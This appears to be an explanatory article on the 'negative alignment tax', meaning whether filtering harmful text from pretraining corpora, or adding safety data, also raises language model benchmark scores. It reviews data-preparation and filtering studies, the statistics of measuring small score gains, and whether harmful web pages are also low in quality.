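# Claims that safety filtering and safety data in pretraining also improve language model capability

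## What a negative alignment tax would be, and how it is measured

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text corpus. Most of that corpus comes from the public web, so it includes insults, threats and instructions for crimes. Developers mostly deal with the consequences later, in post-training, when they use example answers and human preferences to turn the pretrained (base) model into an assistant that declines some requests. They can also act earlier by removing harmful documents from the pretraining text, rewriting them, or adding examples of safe behaviour.

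Researchers usually expect a safer model to be somewhat less capable, and they call the loss an alignment tax. Some studies of pretraining data found no loss, and in some the safer model scored higher on standard tests. Such a gain is called a negative alignment tax. Whether a result counts as one depends on how the developers prepared the text, which tests they ran, and what they compared the model with.

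### From web pages to training text

Pretraining text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by periodic snapshots. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) followed such text through the whole preparation process at the chip company Nvidia and measured what several of the steps contributed.

Deduplication comes first. A program computes a 128-bit hash, or fingerprint, for every document and keeps one document for each fingerprint. A fuzzier comparison then removes near-copies. Next, heuristic rules discard pages with, for instance, too many symbols per word or phrases repeated too often. Parmar and colleagues also use a small language model trained on good sources to measure each page's perplexity, meaning how badly the model predicts the page's words. They discard pages that look too unlike those sources.

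To measure the effect of this cleaning, they trained models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 300 billion tokens each. The average test score was 57.18 on raw text, 58.93 after deduplication and 59.50 after quality filtering. Neither step had anything to do with safety, so a similar gain from a safety filter may come from general cleaning rather than from the removal of unsafe text.

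Many filters rely on a classifier. Developers label a small sample of pages, train a model to reproduce the labels, and use it to score every page in the corpus. They then choose a threshold and drop the pages that fail it. The same method is used for quality, toxicity and safety filters, with only the labels changed. A quality filter keeps text resembling encyclopedia or educational pages. A toxicity filter removes profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit text, and a safety filter also removes text such as advice that enables crime or injury. A stricter threshold removes more bad pages but also more good ones.

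*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) proposed a filter with two thresholds. A language model would score each document from 0 to 100 for an unwanted behaviour, such as deception. The filter would remove documents that scored above the higher threshold, and a language model would rewrite those that scored between the two. Clarke trained no models to test the idea and expected it to reduce capability somewhat.

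### How researchers score a base model

A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so its tests have to be posed as text to continue. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator gives the model a question and measures the probability it assigns to each candidate answer as the continuation. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, and the score is the share of questions it gets right. In benchmarks without answer options, the model produces its own answer. For TriviaQA, it answers factual questions and the evaluator checks its answers against accepted ones, while for LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains only the question, and few-shot if some solved examples come before the question.

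Language models tend to assign lower probabilities to long answers than to short ones, so evaluators correct for length, commonly by averaging over tokens. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) instead used log[P(a|q)/P(a)] for some of its tests, which measures how much the question q raises the probability of the answer a. This choice significantly changed the scores.

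The average that Parmar and colleagues reported covers six zero-shot benchmarks of everyday reasoning, school science and reading. They added MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, only where their models could beat chance. Even then, models with 8 billion parameters scored between 26.6 and 28.3 percent, while guessing among four options gives 25. A developer could delete every medical page from such a model's corpus and barely lower its MMLU score, because the score is already close to chance. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore informative only for models that were already doing well on the test.

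### The alignment tax and its opposite

Alignment's burden was at first described as extra development time. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked readers to vote on the proposition, hosted on the Alignment Forum, that a careful project would take at least 50 percent longer to build an aligned advanced AI than a project cutting every corner would take to build an unaligned one, or two years longer if that is less. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk at a conference of effective altruists, discussed ways to reduce the "alignment tax". LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, extra compute and lower performance in the tax. Its best case is "No Tax", so it does not allow for a gain.

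In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the AI researcher Jan Leike separates these costs. A capability has a performance tax if the more aligned model performs worse on it than the unaligned model. Leike says this tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. Studies of pretraining data measure the performance tax.

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried to measure the alignment tax in 2021. They tested their models with and without a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two Python programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, it lowered scores slightly at every size. But the format of the LAMBADA questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so a tax that small could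 easily appear or disappear depending on the format.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported an alignment tax on some academic language tasks when the company trained GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers the second model scores highly. Mixing a small fraction of the original pretraining data into this training removed most of the performance loss, and the new models outperformed GPT-3 on several tasks.

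Three months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported "alignment bonuses". Their small models scored much worse after the training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than their base models on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests. Much of the gain probably arose because the solved examples in few-shot tests show a base model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, while zero-shot tests include no such examples. If the trained model's advantage disappears once the base model has seen examples, the training has mostly taught the model to recognize what is wanted without them, and has added little knowledge. OpenAI similarly described its own method as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, with less than 2 percent of the compute and data used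 in pretraining.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) used the phrase "negative alignment tax" for a method that rewards each correct step of a mathematical solution. The baseline was another training method, which rewards only a correct final answer, rather than a model that had neither kind of training.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by Cameron Berg and co-authors, argues that commercial pressure towards more capable AI will continue whatever safety researchers do. It predicts that developers under that pressure will neglect a safety technique that reduces performance but adopt one that improves it, even if they care nothing for safety. Its main example is human-feedback training, because every leading laboratory had adopted it. Berg and his co-authors called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic".

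Two commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected to the comparison of GPT-4 with its base model. One pointed out that an assistant that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so usefulness and alignment are nearly the same thing in this comparison. The other doubted that training for harmlessness contributed anything, and thought capability would more likely rise than fall if human raters rewarded only helpfulness. A third commenter suggested large synthetic datasets that show good values, which developers might want anyway because synthetic data also improves capability. This suggestion is much closer to pretraining than the evidence from 2021 to 2023, all of which concerned prompts or post-training.

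### The tax as a number

For two models of the same design, with equal training compute, the tax on a benchmark is

T = C(baseline) − C(intervention)

where C is the score on that benchmark. If the baseline scores 59 and the model with the safety intervention 58, T is 1 point. If the safer model scores 60, T is −1 and the tax is negative. Each benchmark gives its own T, and the signs can differ. The larger models of Bai and colleagues beat their base models on every benchmark in the set except TriviaQA.

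Leike prefers to measure the tax as the extra compute the safer model needs at inference to match the old score. If it has to produce two answers each time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. That figure is easy to convert into money, but studies of pretraining data generally report scores.

Two models of the same size use equal compute when they train on the same number of tokens. A filter that removes a tenth of the corpus may leave the developer short of tokens, and the developer must then repeat text or add new text to make up the difference. Running the filter also takes compute, which the formula leaves out. Clarke estimated that running a language model over all the training data would take about 4.3 percent of the compute needed to train a model like GPT-3.

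A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. Both models normally answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question cancels part of the error. Pooling many benchmarks also reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

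Published gains are often smaller than this. In one experiment, Parmar and colleagues applied a further selection method to text they had already cleaned, and the average score rose from 54.30 to 54.44. They reported no error bars. A single benchmark would need about 127,000 questions for its standard error to be as small as that 0.14-point gain.

Adding more test questions does not reduce seed variation, the difference in scores between training runs that use the same recipe. Each run starts from random numbers and takes the documents in a random order, so it produces a somewhat different model. The formula above treats the model as fixed and covers only the sampling error from the choice of questions. The variance between runs adds to the variance from that error. It can only be measured by training several times, which is expensive in pretraining. With one run per dataset, researchers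 cannot distinguish a small effect of the data from seed variation.

### No cost, a gain, and a gain from safety

"Negative alignment tax" can refer to any of three claims, which the table lists from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

| Claim | What T must look like | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable cost | Close to zero, within the error | Enough questions to have caught a loss that matters |
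| A measured gain | Below zero by more than the error | Several seeds, or an effect much larger than seed variation |
| A gain caused by safety itself | Below zero against a control as well | A control whose text changed in the same other ways, but not in harmfulness |

A study may find no detectable loss of capability because it is too small to detect one. Bai and colleagues measured a gain, at least on zero-shot tests, but they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and found that the two often conflict. Their result therefore does not show that the harmlessness training produced the gain.

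The same difficulty is worse in pretraining, because removing harmful text from a corpus also changes its other properties. Average quality may rise if the harmful pages were also badly written. The number of unique tokens falls, and the model may see the remaining documents more often. When Parmar and colleagues limited a sampling method to one pass over each source, the average score was 67.14. With limits of two and four passes, it was 66.50 and 66.61. Keeping the older copy of a duplicated document gave 60.47 and keeping the newer one gave 58.93, a gap nearly as large as the whole benefit they measured from deduplication.

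Topic coverage also shifts. Clarke gives the example of a model that becomes worse at recognising deception because it has never read deceptive text. Rewriting and added examples change the style of the corpus, often towards tidy explanatory prose, and a filter can do the same by favouring one kind of page. Parmar and colleagues used a program to pick web pages that resembled a reference set of good documents. The average score was 54.71 when the reference set was Wikipedia and books, and 53.71 when it was scientific papers and texts from the US National Institutes of Health. Both sets were good-quality text, so part of a filter's benefit may come from making the corpus more like the test questions. SafeLM, a project whose developers filtered web text, rewrote some of it and added examples of refusals, changed most of these things at once.

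## Whether harmful web pages are also low-quality pages

Researchers can test whether harmful pages are usually badly written by scoring documents for both harm and quality, which doesn't require training a model. Their measurements show a weak relation that varies by type of text. Pages from pornographic sites are mostly poorly written, while novels and war reporting score high on both quality and toxicity. The classifiers also make the relation harder to measure, because some quality labels already count toxicity as a defect and some safety classifiers flag junk pages by mistake.

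### Toxic text in C4 and the Pile

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored the documents in two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code, legal texts and research papers.

The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a scoring service trained on comments from online forums. It rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. The quality scores come from the classifier behind Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which scores text higher the more it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. There were no human judgments to check either score against, so "toxic" and "high-quality" here mean only that a classifier scored the text that way.

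Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity. When they sorted the documents by quality instead, they found little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between the low-quality and high-quality groups. Both results can be true if toxic documents are a small part of the corpus, because a few well-written toxic documents barely change the average toxicity of a large high-quality group.

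Books explain part of the pattern. The books in the Pile are mostly well edited and have high quality scores, but they also contain far more strong language and sex than the other sources. This explanation fits C4 less well, because C4 consists of web pages and could contain text from books only where someone has posted it online. Length may also matter. Highly toxic documents were longer by a factor of 2.5 in C4 and 3.5 in the Pile, and the high-quality documents in C4 were also longer than the rest.

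Research papers, biomedical text from the PubMed database and computer code all received low quality scores. Such text looks unlike an encyclopedia or a novel, but few people would call it careless. Longpre and colleagues warned that this kind of quality filter may discard useful specialised material.

Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Measured quality fell in the later versions, and toxicity fell slightly too. If toxicity were mainly a symptom of poor text, it should have risen as quality fell.

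### Two meanings of quality

Parmar and colleagues labelled pages from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by quality, toxicity, topic and type of document. They trained their quality classifier on 25,000 pages that annotators had rated high, medium or low for correct grammar, coherence, complete sentences and useful content. It matched the annotators' ratings on 83 percent of a held-out set. These criteria are closer to what readers mean by good writing than resemblance to Wikipedia is.

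Under this definition, science, health and law had the largest shares of high-quality pages. The science result is nearly the opposite of the PaLM classifier's, which gave academic and biomedical text low scores. The two groups scored somewhat different text, one using web pages about science and the other research papers, but much of the disagreement probably comes from their definitions of quality.

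Pages on adult topics and pages from online communities were mostly low in quality and had the highest shares of toxic content. Some of this overlap arises because Parmar and colleagues told their annotators to mark any page with pornographic, profane or toxic content as low quality, however well written it was. A classifier trained on these labels will therefore rate toxic pages as low quality.

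Pages on "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality text, and the toxicity classifier flagged many of them. Most were news articles, apparently on topics such as war and protest. The annotation rule should have pushed these pages towards low quality, so their high rank is stronger evidence about whether harmful pages are low-quality than the overlap on adult pages. A toxicity filter would remove some high-quality text as well as low-quality text.

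Developers have since scored whole corpora with Propella-1, a language model that annotates documents for properties such as safety and educational value. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities used it to compare their own synthetic corpus, SYNTH, with other open corpora. FineWiki, a corpus made from Wikipedia, matched SYNTH at the top of the safety scale but scored lower on signs of reasoning. Cleaned web corpora showed more signs of reasoning than FineWiki but scored lower on safety.

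Such an annotator might give high scores merely for encyclopedic style. To test this, the SYNTH researchers scored 100 English documents from each of six corpora with a second classifier, which rates educational value from 0 to 5. SYNTH had the highest mean, at 2.23. The high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus, averaged 1.72 and FineWiki averaged 1.64, a difference within the margin of error. Plain FineWeb, another web corpus, had the lowest mean, at 1.21. The second classifier therefore does not simply rate Wikipedia text highest, although SYNTH is itself based on Wikipedia articles. Because these figures are averages over whole corpora, they cannot show whether the unsafe pages in a corpus are also its low-quality pages.

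### Harm rates before and after quality filtering

If harmful pages were mostly low-quality, quality-filtered corpora should contain fewer of them. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured harm in one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl is nearly raw. C4 and FineWeb are made from it, and their developers filtered for quality and removed pages containing certain hateful or sexual words.

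GPT-4 Omni, working from a prompt, sorted the pages into three groups. A toxic page promotes or enables harm, for example by explaining how to buy drugs on hidden markets. A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as clinical guidelines for eating disorders do. All other pages count as safe. The table gives the share of pages in each group and breaks down the toxic pages by kind of harm. A toxic page can fall under several kinds.

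| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb contained almost as large a share of toxic pages as Common Crawl. Sexual pages were less than half as common in FineWeb, but every other kind of toxic page was more common. The self-harm category, which consists mainly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, nearly doubled. C4 had half the toxic share of Common Crawl, mostly because it had far fewer sexual pages. Word lists may account for some of that drop, since they catch explicit vocabulary regardless of writing quality.

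Apart from pornography, toxic pages seem to pass quality filters at least as often as other pages do. Mendu and colleagues point to the mix of topics as a reason. Quality filters remove many shopping pages, so news, health, law and sensitive subjects make up a larger share of what remains. An ordinary-looking page with harmful health advice can pass a filter that removes product listings.

With a million pages per corpus, sampling error is negligible, but labelling error is not. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two experts, the prompt found 79 percent of the pages they considered toxic, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. Mendu and colleagues had deliberately included many harmful pages in this set. In a corpus where about 4 percent of pages are harmful, a larger share of the flags will be wrong because there are proportionally more harmless pages to flag by mistake.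 Differences of 0.1 points between corpora may therefore mean little, but the fall in sexual pages is much larger.

On the same test set, Perspective API found only 51 percent of the toxic pages. It is designed to detect insults, threats and obscenity, which a calm guide to financial fraud may not contain. The toxic documents that Longpre and colleagues found to be well written are therefore only part of what a safety filter is meant to remove.

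### Whose pages a harm filter removes

Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, to label web pages without the prompt. They trained it on 253,000 pages labelled using the prompt. It processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels the page separately for each of the five kinds of harm. According to the prompt-based labels, it found 81 percent of the toxic pages, and 88 percent of the pages it flagged as toxic were toxic.

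It did much worse on hate and violence, where it found 44 percent of the toxic pages and only 59 percent of its flags were correct. Across all kinds of harm, most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. The prompt had the same weakness. Groups often targeted by hatred appear in many such reports, so a filter with this error is likely to remove a larger share of the text about them than of the text about other people. The removed pages would often be news, which Parmar and colleagues ranked among the best-written types of document.

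Longpre and colleagues note related faults in Perspective API, which marks some neutral text as toxic and was trained on data that reflects the values of the people who labelled it. A filter can therefore narrow the range of people and views in a corpus without improving the remaining text.

### The SafeLM classifier and its errors

Maini, Goyal and colleagues, who developed SafeLM, wanted a wider definition of harm than toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes their scale, which runs from 0 for safe to 5 for highly unsafe and gives each page the highest score that any part of it deserves. Mild swearing or a casual mention of alcohol scores 1. Amateur medical or financial advice scores 2, as does a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. Stereotypes and brief references to weapons or self-harm score 3. Slurs and detailed advice that could lead to harm score 4, and hate speech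 and instructions for crimes score 5. Grammar, coherence and usefulness do not affect the score.

GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages on this scale, and Maini and colleagues used its scores to train and test cheaper classifiers. Their final method scores each page with both a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small text-embedding model, then keeps the higher score. This catches more unsafe pages but also mistakenly flags more safe ones.

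| Method | Share found of pages scored 1 or more | Share found of pages scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier for chats | 10% | 26% |
| SafeLM's pair of models | 95% | 75% |

The profanity checker, which the Pile's developers used for filtering, missed more than nine in ten pages at either threshold, so a corpus can pass a profanity filter and still contain a lot of text that is unsafe on SafeLM's scale.

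Maini and colleagues also proposed a "data safety report card" to accompany every new corpus. It shows how the pages are distributed over the six scores and how often certain phrases occur per million tokens, in 14 categories such as violent crime, fraud and self-harm. Parts of the corpus with lower scores contained fewer of these phrases, which is some evidence that the scores track harmful subjects. But the phrase list includes "suicide hotline", "data breach" and "hate speech", which are common in prevention advice and news reports. The card doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the harmful material is badly written.

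*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), a study of adding moral reflections to training documents, applied a SafeLM classifier to Dolma 3, another large open corpus. The classifier scored 4.7 percent of the distinct documents at 3 or above. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then rescored samples of these documents. It gave lower scores to 85 percent of the sampled documents that had scored 3 and 98 percent of those that had scored 4. Of 975 documents with the top score of 5, it confirmed the score for 2.7 percent and judged 61 percent to be benign.

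These errors greatly change the apparent amount of harm. Documents with a score of 3 made up 2.7 percent of Dolma 3, and if 85 percent of them belong lower on the scale, only about 0.4 percent of the corpus remains in that group. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Claude's scores are also model judgments rather than a human standard. Minder and colleagues used the single embedding model that SafeLM's developers released, not the pair that filtered SafeLM's own data. The pair probably raises more false alarms, because Maini and colleagues found it stricter and more likely to flag safe pages.

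The documents that the classifier wrongly scored 5 were typically domain registration records, lists of piracy keywords, spam written to attract search engines, safety data sheets and source code. Spam and keyword lists are poor training text, so removing them by mistake improves the corpus, and any benefit would look like a benefit of safety filtering. Source code and safety data sheets can be useful, so removing them may make the model less capable. Minder and colleagues did not count how many of the errors were junk, so the net effect is unknown.

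### How much overlap could matter

Even if most harmful pages were also low-quality, a narrow safety filter could improve a corpus only to a limited extent. If 50 of 1,000 pages are harmful and 200 are low-quality, removing the harmful pages eliminates only the low-quality pages that are also harmful, which is at most 50 of the 200.

| Harmful pages that are also poor | Poor pages left among 950 | Share of poor pages left |
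|---|---|---|
| 10 (the traits are independent) | 190 | 20.0% |
| 25 (half) | 175 | 18.4% |
| 50 (all) | 150 | 15.8% |

In general, if h is the harmful share of the corpus, q the poor share, and r the share of harmful pages that are poor, the poor share after filtering is

(q − hr)/(1 − h)

The filter improves average quality only if r is greater than q, that is, if harmful pages are poor more often than pages in general. If harmful pages are better written than average, as the toxic documents in C4 and the Pile were, filtering slightly lowers average quality. If only 5 of the 50 harmful pages were poor, filtering would raise the share of poor pages from 20 to 20.5 percent.

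The filter in this example removes at most 50 of the 200 poor pages, or a quarter. In Parmar and colleagues' experiment, quality filtering raised the average score by 0.57 points. If that filtering had removed all the poor pages, and the gain were proportional to the number removed, removing a quarter of them would raise the score by about 0.14 points. Few studies could detect a gain that small. The estimate would be too low if harmful poor pages damage training more than other poor pages do.

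The limit also depends on the threshold. Keeping only documents that the SafeLM classifier scores 0 would remove 22.6 percent of the distinct documents in Dolma 3, rather than 5 percent. In a corpus of 1,000 pages, 200 of them poor, that would remove 226 pages. If half of the removed pages were poor, the poor share would fall from 20 to 11.2 percent. A safety filter with such a low threshold could therefore improve a corpus considerably by removing poor text, even if few of the pages it removed were dangerous.

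## Quality filters and toxicity filters compared on one corpus

Developers can score documents to see what a filter removes, but they have to train a model to measure how the removal affects capability. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, in what was then the largest published experiment of its kind. Their quality filter raised question-answering scores but did not make the models less toxic. Their toxicity filter made the models much less toxic but lowered question-answering scores. Later reports that safety filtering improves capability appear to conflict with this last result, and the difference needs to be explained.

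### Filters, inverse filters and three tests

The experiment used the two classifiers already described, Perspective API for toxicity and the PaLM classifier for quality. Longpre and colleagues removed every document that scored worse than a threshold, pretrained a new model on the rest, and repeated this for several thresholds. They also built an inverse quality filter, which removes the text most like Wikipedia and books, and an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic text.

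Longpre and colleagues did not apply the obscene-word list that C4's original developers used to drop pages, so their version of C4 contained more toxic text than the usual one.

The researchers gave each model three tests. For question answering, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of one task) on a dataset called Natural Questions, then tested it on 27 question sets, including Natural Questions. The sets covered topics such as Wikipedia articles, web pages, biomedicine, school science and common sense. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned the model on text that people had labelled as offensive or harmless, then measured how reliably it ranked offensive examples above harmless ones.

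The toxic generation test involved no fine-tuning. The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and Perspective API scored them. The result is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. Another set of prompts mentioned gender, race or religion, and for these the result is the share of all continuations that Perspective API flagged.

The table gives the average change on each test as a percentage of the unfiltered model's score. Higher numbers are better in the first two results columns and worse in the last.

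| Text removed from C4 | Share kept | Question answering | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Lowest quality | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Highest quality (inverse) | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Most toxic | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
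| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Most toxic | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic (inverse) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

A conference poster by Longpre and colleagues gives −2.7 for the toxicity filter that kept 76 percent of the text, but the full results give that figure for the filter that kept 61 percent.

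### The cost of removing toxic text

Every quality filter improved question answering, and the lightest one helped most. The lightest toxicity filter raised scores negligibly, and the others lowered them, by more at each stricter threshold.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model per filter, so any single difference of a point or so could be seed variation. The steady decline across the toxicity filters is harder to attribute to chance, because if the filters had no effect, five independent runs would fall in this order about once in 120 tries. The quality results have no such order, and the gap between +2.5 and +1.0 for two similar filters may be mostly noise. The evidence for quality filtering is that all four models beat the baseline, while the model trained without the best text did much worse.

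The inverse toxicity filter improved question answering by 1.7 percent, although it made the corpus more toxic on average by removing the least toxic pages. Those pages may well have included many product listings and standard notices, from which a model learns little, but Longpre and colleagues did not examine them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), however, adding toxic posts from the forum 4chan left general test scores almost unchanged.

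Removing toxic text also made the models worse at recognising it. With the strictest filter, the score on the hardest identification test fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. The model whose corpus had the least toxic text removed scored highest on all four identification tests, but it also generated the most toxic text. A corpus that suits a content moderation model might therefore not suit a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues recommended keeping toxic text in pretraining so that models learn to identify it, and using later training or output controls to stop them from producing it.

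The filtering method also matters. The original C4 word list kept 79 percent of the text and reduced toxic generation by 25.6 percent, while the classifier that kept 76 percent reduced it by 35.0 percent. Both lowered toxicity identification by 1.8 percent.

### Whether quality filtering makes a model safer

All four quality-filtered models generated 7 to 11 percent more toxic text than the unfiltered model. These experiments do not support the idea that quality filtering makes models safer as a side effect, by removing harmful text along with badly written text.

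The increase is less certain than it appears from those figures. The inverse quality filter raised toxic generation by almost as much, 9.7 percent, and it is odd that removing the best text would have nearly the same effect as removing the worst. All five models in the quality experiments shared one baseline, so if that baseline happened to be unusually low in toxicity, every filtered model would look more toxic by comparison.

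Longpre and colleagues list two different sets of results for unfiltered C4, one for the toxicity experiments and one for the quality experiments. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, Perspective API flagged 3.9 percent of continuations in one set and 3.4 percent in the other. The quality-filtered models scored between 3.8 and 4.3 percent. Their average increase in toxic generation is 7 to 11 percent against the baseline that scored 3.4 percent, but 3 to 6 percent against the one that scored 3.9 percent. The smaller increase is still positive for every filter, but it is close to the difference between the two baselines.

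The most cautious interpretation is that quality filtering raised capability but did not reduce toxic output. Toxicity filtering did reduce it. On the same prompts, the share of outputs flagged as toxic fell from 3.9 to 1.2 percent under the strictest filter. The 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart, so the drop is far too large for sampling noise to explain.

The measurement of that reduction is somewhat circular, because Perspective API was used both to select the text for removal and to score the output. A model may have learned to avoid whatever the classifier flags, including harmless words. The test also covered only rude, threatening or sexual language. It did not measure whether a model would explain how to commit a crime, so these experiments don't show how either filter affects that kind of safety.

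### Whether lost text explains the cost

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the toxicity filter may have lowered question-answering scores by leaving less text to train on. Results from three of their models, each trained on C4 with about a quarter of the text removed, make this doubtful. Question-answering scores rose by 1.2 percent when the removed text was the lowest in quality, fell by 2.0 percent when it was the most toxic, and fell by 3.1 percent when it was the highest in quality.

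This comparison alone does not show whether the toxic pages were more useful than average. Removing any quarter of the text might lower performance by 2 percent. In that case the toxic pages were only average, and the quality filter had a benefit of 3.2 percent that outweighed the loss. Training a model on a random three quarters of C4 would help distinguish between the two explanations, but Longpre and colleagues did not do this.

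Longpre and colleagues report training the 1.5-billion-parameter models for 88,064 steps, each with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. That is about 185 billion tokens, while unfiltered C4 contains 226 billion, so even the baseline model trained on only part of its corpus.

| Corpus | Tokens available | Passes over the corpus in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 226 billion | 0.8 |
| Toxicity filter, 95% kept | 215 billion | 0.9 |
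| Toxicity filter, 86% kept | 194 billion | 1.0 |
| Toxicity filter, 76% kept | 171 billion | 1.1 |
| Toxicity filter, 61% kept | 137 billion | 1.3 |
| Quality filter, 46% kept | 103 billion | 1.8 |

The models whose toxicity filters kept 95 and 86 percent of C4 trained on as much new text as the baseline but scored 0.7 and 1.2 percent lower. Those differences are small for single runs, but a shortage of text cannot have caused them. The model with the next stricter toxicity filter had to repeat only about a twelfth of its corpus. The strictest quality filter led to far more repetition than any toxicity filter, and that model still beat the baseline. The toxicity filters therefore seem to lower scores mainly because of which pages they remove.

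Experiments on the Pile support the same conclusion. Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time and found that dropping all code and mathematics, 19 percent of the corpus, lowered question-answering performance by only 0.1 percent. Dropping the Common Crawl pages, 27 percent of the corpus, lowered it by 4.8 percent. They attribute the difference to the wide range of topics that web pages cover.

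A toxicity filter can narrow that range. Toxic documents in C4 tend to be long and have good quality scores, so each one may contain more usable information than an average page. The losses were also uneven. Performance on biomedical questions fell about 3 percent once the filter removed 5 percent of the text, and stricter filters barely changed this. This is possibly because Perspective API flags medical pages that discuss sex or the body, but nobody tested that explanation.

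### What the quality classifier and the tests measured

The 2023 quality classifier was simple. Its quality score depended on which words a document contained, not their order, so it could not distinguish a coherent argument from the same words shuffled.

The filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books helped more with academic and biomedical questions than with questions about Wikipedia or books. With the lightest filter, scores rose by more than 6 percent on the academic and biomedical questions but by only 1.2 percent on Wikipedia questions, and they fell by 2.2 percent on questions about books. The stricter filters increased the loss on books to 6.7 percent. The book result is weak evidence because it comes from a single dataset, but the wider pattern shows that the classifier's score poorly predicts which subjects will benefit.

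*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers an explanation for such puzzles. A quality classifier ranks pages by how clearly they differ from ordinary web text, which also ranks some parts of its own reference set higher than others. The higher-ranked parts usually suit the benchmarks, so a filter can raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting the reference texts. If this is right, the 2023 gains came partly from removing noise, and resemblance to Wikipedia and books mattered less than the classifier's design suggests.

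Fine-tuning also makes the results harder to compare with later work, which mostly tests base models with prompts alone. Before the question-answering tests, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions for 50,000 steps of 128 examples. This teaches every model the format of the task and may hide part of what it gained or lost in pretraining. They chose fine-tuning because it suits models of this size, and they suspected that prompted tests would give similar results but could not confirm it. A drop of 2 percent after fine-tuning is therefore not directly comparable with a change of 2 points in a zero-shot score.

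### The detoxification studies of 2021

Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had found a drawback to toxicity filtering in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API. These filters kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents, respectively.

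When the prompt was harmless, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44 percent for the standard model to 17 percent under the strictest filter. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, also fell, from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. The strictest filter also raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

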